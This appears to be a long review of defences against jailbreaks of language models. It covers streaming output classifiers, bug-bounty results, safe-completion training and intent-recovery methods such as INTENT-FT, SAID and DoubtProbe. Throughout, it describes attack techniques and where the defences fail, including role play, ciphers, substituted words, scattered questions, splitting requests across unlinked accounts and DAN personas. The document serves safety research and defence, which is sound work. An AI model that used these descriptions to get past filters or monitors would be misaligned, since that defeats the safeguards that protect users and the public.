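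There is also some direct evidence that output filters cope with unfamiliar disguises. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that their output classifiers did better on jailbreak techniques missing from the training data than on familiar ones. They suggest this is because a new technique changes how the request looks but leads to much the same answers. They also suggest, less flatteringly for the classifiers, that the unfamiliar techniques tended to damage the answers and so made them look suspicious.

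### Scoring an unfinished answer

Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so a filter that waited for the complete answer would make every user wait too. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built instead estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once that estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

Each training example has a single label y for the whole answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training reduces

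$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y, p_k)$$

T is the number of tokens, and pₖ is the score after the first k tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The first term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It helps keep the classifier from overfitting its examples.

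Suppose a harmful answer has four sentences, and the classifier's scores after each one are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the service stops during the fourth sentence, when the user has already read the first three. During training, the score of 0.02 would incur a penalty of 3.9 and the score of 0.85 only 0.16. But the first sentence may be harmless, and a harmless answer could begin the same way, so the formula penalises the classifier for judging the opening correctly.

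Cunningham and colleagues changed this when they trained a probe on the model's internal activations. They gave each position t a weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\bar z_j/\tau)}$$

where z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positive raw scores indicate harm. If τ is 1 and the raw scores at three positions are −2, −1 and 3, the weights are less than 1%, about 2% and nearly 98%. The probe can now treat a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless answer, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the most alarming position, where a false alarm would have stopped the text. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single alarming word from ending an answer.

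An output classifier can correctly flag an answer but do so after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues cut off answers at the token where their classifier would have stopped them, then had a language model judge the visible part. In 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, that part was already harmful. The system failed to block another 3.3% at all. Software faults can also leak text. During one test, a fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant briefly appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. An operator could hold back the newest text until the classifier has seen more, but this would delay everyone's answers.

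### What the first Constitutional Classifiers achieved

Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training data from a constitution that listed forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining how soap and batteries work. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers removed accidental refusals, then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks and added harmless material that contractors had collected.

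The researchers tested two versions, and the best-known results come from both. A bug bounty for the prototype offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a technique that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it.

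Willison criticised the all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores implied, because participants had gained points by getting very long answers or by rewording questions to sound innocent.

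They also argue that partial success is worth much less when a project has many steps. In their example, someone completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the filters let full detail through for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. For a ten-step project, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% without filters to about 7% with them. They acknowledge that real steps aren't independent and that a person who fails can ask again, so the filters' true benefit is probably smaller.

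The improved version used smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% doesn't represent typical attempts. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

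Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports the results of a public demonstration in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists role-play scenarios among the most successful strategies, alongside ciphers and substituted words. It doesn't report how often role play worked, or whether it got past the classifiers or only the model behind them. Still, role play's place on that list is a reason not to assume that an output filter makes scenarios ineffective.

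### Reading the request and the answer together

An answer that is harmless on its own can be harmful as a reply to a particular request. In one kind of attack on the first version, the user told the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent ones, such as "food flavorings". A classifier that checked only the answer could not link these names to the chemicals. In another, the user scattered a harmful question through a longer text, so the input classifier detected no complete request.

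Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of the answer together with everything before it. The classifier now reads substituted words together with the instruction that defined them, and a scattered question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it.

The exchange classifier also reads the story or pretext, so it may lose some of the protection that comes from not seeing it. Hong and colleagues found that changing the description of the requested behaviour could change an automated judge's verdict on the same output. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an operator could keep an output-only classifier as well, but they did not test the combination.

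They tested four systems. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
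| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the rate in the first row, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier on average, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The three newer systems together had eight, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the questions and rewards also changed between tests, so the classifiers may not account for the whole improvement.

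The system in the last row is the successor that Anthropic considers ready for production. Its probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges on to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those, the final score is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's raw score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. This is still on the suspicious side, but much lower than the probe's score alone. Combining a probe with a classifier helps because, in tests on past jailbreak attempts, their mistakes were less similar than those of two classifiers.

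Anthropic reports that the current system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% in the 2025 figures, and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, down from 0.38%. Anthropic calls the second change an 87% drop, but when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The 2025 attack success rate of 4.4% has no direct replacement because the newer tests count vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

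Testers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production result therefore reflects what one group of testers achieved under particular conditions.

### Fiction and dual-use answers

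A scene can fall between a full procedure and a vague allusion. For example, a character might name real equipment but skip two steps and get a quantity wrong. Whether a reader could use the passage depends on what they already know, but the filter must either show it or block it. Sharma and colleagues found that their automated grading sometimes confused general knowledge with actionable information, and a classifier trained on similar judgements could make the same mistake.

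Dual-use answers pose the same problem even without a fictional scenario, since an accurate explanation of how a toxin affects the body could help a toxicologist or a poisoner. With the improved 2025 classifiers, refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

Blocking the whole answer is often unnecessary, because much of it may be safe. A model can instead learn to write the safe part.

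### Rewarding a safe answer

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. They criticise refusal training for making the model judge the request as either acceptable or unacceptable. Their example is two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered fully when the prompt read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began "Tell me how". GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for the engineering version, but pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

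Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each response i the reward

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. The multiplication means that a severely unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe answer earns more as it becomes more useful, and suggesting a good alternative also counts as useful. For requests related to wrongdoing, OpenAI's test for safety is "meaningful facilitation", which asks whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

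Intent still matters in one respect. If a user openly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information it would give someone else.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts. It was about as safe as the refusal-trained model on openly malicious prompts overall, but slightly less safe in the category covering illegal acts. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 and found that GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers to dual-use prompts was 9 percentage points higher. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training as well, because the two models differ in many other ways.

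Language models graded those answers against OpenAI's own policies, so the grading and the training could miss the same problems. Human reviewers who did not see the policies also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, which provides a useful check.

| Pair | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completions | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe-completions |
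|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The difference in helpfulness is much larger than the difference in safety. The newer models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

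The prompts came from ordinary use, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks designed to defeat this training. The results therefore support safe-completions for ambiguous requests, but they are weaker evidence that the method works against a scenario someone has built to make operational detail look appropriate.

Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also describes a preference for more helpful answers that stay within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe alternatives to bare refusals, and proposes keeping the model's decision to refuse while making the reply more constructive.

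### A novelist's poisoning scene

Suppose a novelist writing a country-house mystery asks how a character could poison her husband at dinner without the family doctor noticing, and wants the scene to feel accurate. Someone planning a real poisoning could send the same message.

The scene needs a motive, an opportunity and a mistake that the detective can find later. A good answer could suggest that the wife sends the maid away and pours the wine herself, which the maid finds odd the next morning. The doctor has treated the husband's weak heart for years, so he sees what he expects to see. The model could then write the moment itself:

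*She had rehearsed everything except the conversation. He asked about the roses, and she found that she could answer him. When he reached for his glass, she looked at the candle.*

The answer doesn't name a substance or give a dose, source, preparation method or way to defeat a toxicology test. If the plot needs a name, the model can invent one. The reader still learns who did it, how she felt and why the doctor was wrong.

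With invented scores, the reward formula would rank four possible answers like this.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working method, spoken as dialogue | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A scene with some usable details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The scene above, with plot suggestions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The model doesn't have to determine whether the novelist is sincere, because this answer gives her most of what she asked for if she is and only a scene about roses and a candle if she isn't. An output filter should pass this answer and block the first one in the table, even though both tell the same story. However, novelists who want forensic accuracy get less than a reference book might give them.

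### Harm assembled from separate answers

The novelist could come back with more questions, and each might deserve an ordinary answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where a single message achieves a harmful aim, from cases where only several messages together do. It writes the second condition as

$$\bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h$$

Here cᵢ is the content of message i, I is a group of the messages, and h is a harmful aim. The formula means that the group's contents together achieve h. An output filter could judge every answer correctly and still let the user collect the whole procedure, as with requests split into innocent-looking steps. Safe-completion training has the same gap if it scores each answer separately. The ten-step calculation no longer applies, because the filter doesn't remove detail from any step.

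An exchange classifier that reads the whole conversation might detect the combination, but not if the user asks for each part from a different account. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied this case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), using 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests that needed the same capabilities. They allowed a monitor to deny at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitoring policies either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

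One of the ten policies had an exact map from each request to the operation it served, and it failed too. Knowing what every request contributes is therefore not enough if the monitor can't link requests from the same person. The researchers conclude that an effective defence must link identities, make new ones hard to obtain or control what people do with the answers. Linking identities requires verification and monitoring, which reduce privacy, and a chatbot has little control over an answer once someone has read it.

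## Can a defence recover the real request behind the scenario?

An output filter checks for harmful text as it appears. Other defences try to identify the goal inside the scenario first and judge it on its own. Safety training already teaches models to refuse most plain harmful requests, so if a defence could turn every disguised request back into a plain one, the model would refuse most of those too.

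Some researchers have a model restate what the user wants, while others read the model's internal states. Neither approach can recover an intent that the text doesn't contain.

### Training the model to state the intent first

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, propose INTENT-FT, which fine-tunes a model to write a short statement of what the user wants before it answers. The training set is small, with 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions.

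A larger "teacher" model receives each disguised request along with its plain version. It writes out reasoning that leads from the scenario to the plain request, then a safe reply. The model in training gets only the disguised version and learns to produce both the reasoning and the reply. Consistency training uses similar pairs but teaches the model to give its usual refusal without naming the goal.

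If q is the request, s a system message, ρ the statement of intent and y the reply, training reduces the sum over all examples of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\rho \mid s, q) - \log P(y \mid s, q, \rho)$$

Yeo and colleagues treat the statement and the reply as one output, but splitting the formula this way shows that the model has to learn two skills. The first term rewards naming the goal, and the second rewards replying suitably once the model has named it.

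Suppose a model correctly identifies the goal of 90% of disguised requests and replies safely to 95% of those. When it gets the goal wrong, it replies safely only 30% of the time. Overall, it replies safely to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5% of the requests. Of the 11.5% that get unsafe replies, 7 percentage points come from misreading the request, and 4.5 come from reading it correctly and complying anyway.

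Given the request for a thriller scene in which one character explains a dangerous act to another, a model trained with INTENT-FT should first write that the main intent is to obtain working instructions for the act, then give a safe reply. The operator adds an opening tag to the end of every message so that the model starts with this statement.

The 500 ordinary instructions also come with statements of intent. None of these statements labels a request as safe or harmful, because Yeo and colleagues worried that a wrong label would cause an unnecessary refusal.

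The method was tested on 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after training for two of the attacks: a fixed story template and PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt.

| Model | Story template | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% → 0% | 88% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 6% | 99% → 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% → 0% | 98% → 40% |

PAIR had up to 45 tries at each request, and a single success was enough, while the template stayed the same throughout. PAIR's higher rates therefore don't show that rewording is harder to see through than a story.

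The success rates also leave out some harmful answers. A judge scored answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Under PAIR, GPT-4.1-mini's average score after training was still 6.5. Since 40% of requests scored 10, the other 60% averaged about 4.2, so some of the attacks counted as failures probably produced partial help.

### Did the statement of intent make the difference?

Ordinary safety fine-tuning did little against these attacks, and PAIR still succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests. That training included neither disguised requests nor statements of intent, so comparing it with INTENT-FT doesn't show which of the two made INTENT-FT work. Consistency training reduced jailbreaks without any statement of intent, so the disguised examples may account for much of INTENT-FT's effect.

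Two further experiments give a little evidence about whether stating the intent helps. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama to state intents using only the ordinary instructions, it remained easy to jailbreak, so stating an intent is not enough without disguised examples in the training data. Protection grew as they added disguised examples and was already strong with 60. In a larger experiment on a base model, training with statements of intent protected against PAIR much better than training without them, which is better evidence that the statements themselves contribute.

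The method seems to reduce over-refusal. On 250 harmless XSTest prompts, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after INTENT-FT. In one example, a student asks how to "smash" an exam. The trained model interpreted this as doing well, while under other defences the model refused or treated the question as possible cheating. Accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks changed by −4.8 to +1.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

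INTENT-FT also delays the visible refusal. An ordinary chat model usually starts to refuse with its first word, but a model trained with INTENT-FT starts every reply by stating the intent of the request. Erasing the refusal direction from its internal states therefore disabled far fewer refusals than in the original models. Someone who has the weights can still remove much of the protection with a stronger edit, but that edit made the models less accurate on questions about hazardous subjects.

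### Extracting the goal and asking again

Safety-Aware Intent Defense (*SAID*; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It prompts the model about the request through the model's ordinary text interface before letting the model answer.

One defence first instructs the model to ignore stories, examples and indirect phrasing, and to state the user's core goal in one sentence. It splits messages longer than 500 tokens into segments and extracts a goal from each. It then puts a short "safety prefix" in front of each goal, sends the result to the model as a new request, and searches the reply for refusal phrases.

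If s₁ to sₖ are the extracted goals, π is the prefix and M is the model, the decision is

$$D = \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{IsRefusal}\big(M(\pi \oplus s_i)\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and ⋁ means "or". If the model refuses any of the goals, D is 1 and SAID rejects the original message. Otherwise the model answers the original message, with its scenario intact.

For the thriller scene, the extracted goal might be instructions for the dangerous act. The model would probably refuse this plain request, and SAID would then block the scene. But if the model summarised the goal as a tense conversation between two characters, the summary would contain nothing to refuse, and the full scenario would go through.

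To choose the prefix, Chen and colleagues generated 50 candidates and tried them on harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, they picked the prefix that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping a minimum level of usefulness on the harmless ones. Short, neutral wording such as "Can I" worked well on the Guanaco model. Longer polite phrases made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

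The researchers scored the severity of answers from 1 (safe) to 5 and averaged the scores over six kinds of attack. SAID reduced the average for three old models, from 4.34 to 1.05 for Vicuna-7B, from 4.16 to 1.27 for Guanaco, and from 1.55 to 1.03 for Llama 2, which had little room to improve.

SAID's weakest result was against a nested-story attack on Guanaco, where the score fell from 4.54 to 1.94. The harmful aim was spread through a long text, and extracting goals from the whole text at once was only partly effective, though splitting it into segments helped.

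A single refusal blocks the whole message, so the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of extracted goals. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless goals and the errors are independent, a message with five harmless goals has about a 10% chance of being rejected (1 − 0.98⁵).

A more basic problem is that the instruction to ignore background stories can remove legitimate context. If a novelist asks how a character could poison her husband unnoticed, the summary may mention the poisoning but not the novel. SAID would then refuse, although the model could have written a useful scene without a working method. The summary could also leave out the nurse's reason for asking about overdoses.

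### Looking for what a summary has lost

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, expect a summariser to be fooled sometimes and try to use its mistakes as evidence. Their system converts a request Q into a structured summary S, then reconstructs the request from the summary alone:

$$Q \to S \to \hat{Q}$$

The summary records the type of task, the user's apparent goal, the main blocks of content and any steps for decoding or assembling them. The model that writes the reconstruction Q̂ does not receive the original request. A third model call compares the two versions, without considering safety, and blocks the request if important details are missing.

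This works because information missing from the summary S can't reliably reappear in Q̂. If two different requests produce the same summary, nothing that reads only the summary can tell them apart. A model tends to lose information when it summarises a request that hides its goal in pieces of code, and the comparison can detect that loss.

A separate semantic audit asks whether the original request seeks practical help with wrongdoing. DoubtProbe blocks a request if either check fails:

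$$\text{block}(Q) = \text{structural failure} \;\lor\; \text{semantic failure}$$

The structural check might not catch the thriller scene. Its summary might list a creative writing task, two characters and a detailed explanation of a dangerous act. Because a coherent story is easy to summarise, the reconstruction would then closely resemble the original, and the comparison would find nothing missing. Only the audit could then block the request, and it reads the same story as the model it protects.

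Yin and colleagues tested each check separately on Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | DAN personas | PAIR | Code-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% |
| Structural check only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| Semantic audit only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The structural check stopped nearly all the code-like attacks but almost none of the persona attacks. Even with both checks, about a quarter of the 390 DAN prompts got harmful answers. The result was similar with Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate fell from 44.6% to 24.4%.

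In the DAN results, the two checks used alone reduced the attack success rate by 0.5 and 10.2 percentage points. Blocking everything that either one flagged should therefore have left a rate of at least 32.1%, but the full system reduced it to 24.9%. This is probably because the auditor in the full system also receives the reconstruction and checks whether it has softened a harmful aim, while the audit-only version has no reconstruction to compare. Variation between runs may also have contributed. If the first explanation is right, the useful clue about a persona is a reconstruction that leaves out specifically the harmful part.

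Some competing defences stopped more of the DAN prompts but refused far too many ordinary requests. One reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% but refused 95% of ordinary requests. DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of the same ordinary requests and 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. The undefended model had refused none of those suspicious-looking prompts, so DoubtProbe introduced all of those refusals.

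In a test on ten prompts, DoubtProbe increased response time by only about 5%, because its checks run while the model is writing its answer. The system holds the answer back until the checks finish. The increase in computation is larger, because each request needs four extra model calls.

### How a scenario misleads the summariser

Each of these methods requires a model to read the scenario, and the scenario can affect that reading. The clearest evidence comes from Intention Analysis, an earlier method that asks a model to identify the user's intent without training it to do so. PAIR succeeded on 99% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B without this defence and 89% with it. Yeo and colleagues found that the model often missed the hidden harm when it stated the user's intent. In those cases, it accepted the scenario's stated purpose and then answered in the tone the attack had set.

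Even a correct statement of the user's intent isn't always enough. In another experiment, the original models were given statements written by models trained with INTENT-FT as extra context. This stopped nearly all the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4.1-mini and many of those that had worked on Llama. It helped Qwen much less. Qwen often complied despite having a description of the user's aim, much like the models that named the risk in their reasoning while playing villains.

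SAID reduces this second problem by asking the model about the extracted goal in a separate request, without the scenario. The model no longer has a character to play, so it is more likely to refuse as it normally would. But the result then depends on one short summary, which leaves out an honest user's context along with the attacker's. INTENT-FT lets the model see the whole scenario, which can make its answer more useful but also lets the scenario influence that answer.

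### Using the harmfulness signal directly

A defence that reads internal states doesn't need a written summary. Latent Guard, from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, takes the score s from the earlier clustering test, measured at the last token of the user's message, and averages it over the model's L layers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s(h_l)$$

Here hₗ is the state at layer l. Latent Guard flags a request if Δ is positive, which means the request's states are on average closer to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones. In a model with only two layers, scores of 0.2 and −0.1 would average 0.05, so Latent Guard would flag the request.

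Zhao and colleagues built the guard from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It uses states that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. It misses any jailbreak that makes the score negative, as many persuasive rewrites did. Overall, it still detected more persuasive rewrites than Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier, which detected at most 18%.

The guard was less consistent on jailbreak templates. It beat Llama Guard 3 on the two Llama models, but on Qwen2 it caught only 53.5%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

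Latent Guard may also help correct over-refusal. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3. An operator could use this classification to reconsider a refusal, although the researchers tested only the classification, not the answers that would follow.

These results depend heavily on the examples. On a set of texts that OpenAI had compiled to test moderation systems, the Qwen2 version found only 20% to 51% of the harmful ones, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the relevant category raised this to 83% to 95%. The initial rates were low partly because many of the texts were offensive statements, not requests. But an operator who doesn't know which kinds of harm to expect would have trouble choosing the right examples.

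The signal did survive one kind of tampering, fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models but controls the guard itself, though someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the guard out.

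### Separating the goal from the framing

FrameShield, the detector from Farzam and colleagues, uses separate internal representations of a prompt's goal and framing, and flags unusual framings. GoalFrameBench suits this approach because some of its prompts share a goal and others share a framing. When only the framing changes, the parts of the model's internal states that stay constant should relate to the goal. Those that stay constant when only the goal changes should relate to the framing.

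A simple detector of this general kind could measure how far a framing lies from the average one:

$$a(f) = \frac{\lVert f - \mu \rVert}{\sigma}$$

Here f represents the framing of the new request, μ is the average over ordinary requests, and σ is the typical distance from that average. If f is (5, 4), μ is (2, 0) and σ is 2, the distance is 5 and the score is 2.5. With a threshold of 2, the detector would flag the request.

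But an unusual framing doesn't imply a harmful goal. If the separation worked perfectly, f would contain no information about the goal, so a harmless and a harmful request set in the same story would get the same score. The detector could flag a novelist with a strange premise and miss an attacker who claimed to be doing research, because that claim is common.

Unusual framings can be useful evidence if attackers use them more often than honest people do. They should probably prompt a closer look at the request's goal. A detector that blocks on framing alone makes the same mistake Claude v1.3 made with persona prompts.

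### Making the harm signal lead to a refusal

HARC, from Chua and colleagues, addresses a different failure. In the role-play experiments, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but faded just before the answer. HARC trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to act together, so that a model that represents a request as harmful is more likely to refuse it. The training objective also includes the penalty, described earlier, for failing to produce refusal text.

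For the thriller scene, Latent Guard would read the harm signal and leave the decision to software outside the model, while HARC is meant to make the model itself act on the signal. HARC should help most when the scenario leaves the harmful request intact, and less when a rewrite weakens the signal that triggers refusal. The effect on harmless requests also matters, because repairs to internal states that restored refusals in the role-play experiments often made the model refuse more harmless requests too.

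The methods need different kinds of access. SAID and DoubtProbe only have to send text to a model, so a company could use them with someone else's service. INTENT-FT needs fine-tuning access, which a provider can offer without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1-mini. Latent Guard and FrameShield have to read the model's internal states, and HARC has to change the model's weights, so only the model's developer or people running open-weight models can use these three in practice.

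### Comparing the results

The next table summarises the published tests of INTENT-FT, SAID, DoubtProbe and Latent Guard.

| Method | Models | Attacks | Result without → with the defence | Effect on harmless requests | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTENT-FT | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1-mini | Three prompt attacks | 49–99% → 0–49% success | Fewer XSTest refusals on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini | Fine-tuning, and extra text in every reply |
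| SAID | Vicuna-7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B, Guanaco-13B | Six prompt attacks | Average severity 1.55–4.34 → 1.03–1.27 out of 5 | Answer quality fell by 0.03–0.27 points out of 5 | 4–34% more time per token |
| DoubtProbe | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B | Nine sets of prompts | Average success 23.7% → 3.3% (Qwen), 38.7% → 4.4% (Llama) | 1.9% (Qwen) and 4.6% (Llama) refused | About 5% more delay on Qwen, and four extra model calls |
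| Latent Guard | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Three types of jailbreak that had already worked | 42–100% detected | 79–100% of wrongly refused prompts correctly classed as harmless | Almost none |

The methods can't be ranked by the results column because the figures measure different things. INTENT-FT's percentages count only answers with the highest harm score, whereas DoubtProbe's judge counted any answer that gave material help. SAID's numbers measure average severity, which can be low even if a few very harmful answers are mixed in with many refusals. Latent Guard's figures are detection rates, which don't involve judging new answers.

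DoubtProbe's low average attack success rate also obscures its poor result on personas. The 3.3% average for the defended Qwen model gives nine prompt sets equal weight, and the attack success rate was zero on six of them. The DAN prompts, at 24.9%, account for about five sixths of the average. For someone interested in scenario camouflage, the DAN result is more informative than the average.

The DoubtProbe and INTENT-FT papers used the PAIR attack differently. The 4.9% for PAIR in DoubtProbe's main test comes from 82 prompts prepared in advance. INTENT-FT ran PAIR again against each defended model, which is a harder test.

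### Would honest users get an answer?

A defence could do well on all of these tests and still reject most crime fiction, because none of them measures how often real novelists or security staff would get refused. XSTest mainly tests responses to alarming words. Chen and colleagues chose SAID's prefix using everyday instructions and measured the quality of its answers with a general benchmark.

A more useful test would put harmless and harmful goals inside the same stories and professional reasons, then check whether the harmless ones received useful answers. GoalFrameBench's method of changing one part at a time could produce such prompts. Experienced writers and security professionals would need to judge the answers, because a vague reply can be useless to them even though it may not count as a refusal.

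DoubtProbe might be especially likely to block a long creative brief by mistake. Its structural check blocks a request if the reconstruction drops role instructions, constraints or important details. A novelist could easily supply more of these than a short summary can hold. The harmless test prompts weren't designed to find this kind of error.

In security work, recovering the goal may not show whether a request is legitimate, since an authorised tester and a criminal can share that goal. SAID will block both if the model refuses the plain request and let both through if it answers.

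### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers who could adjust their prompts to the finished defence still succeeded on up to 49% of requests with INTENT-FT and 22% with DoubtProbe. SAID and Latent Guard were tested only on prompts prepared without the defence in mind, so SAID's low severity scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may fail to extract a well-hidden intent, and an attacker who knows about the summary has a reason to target that step.
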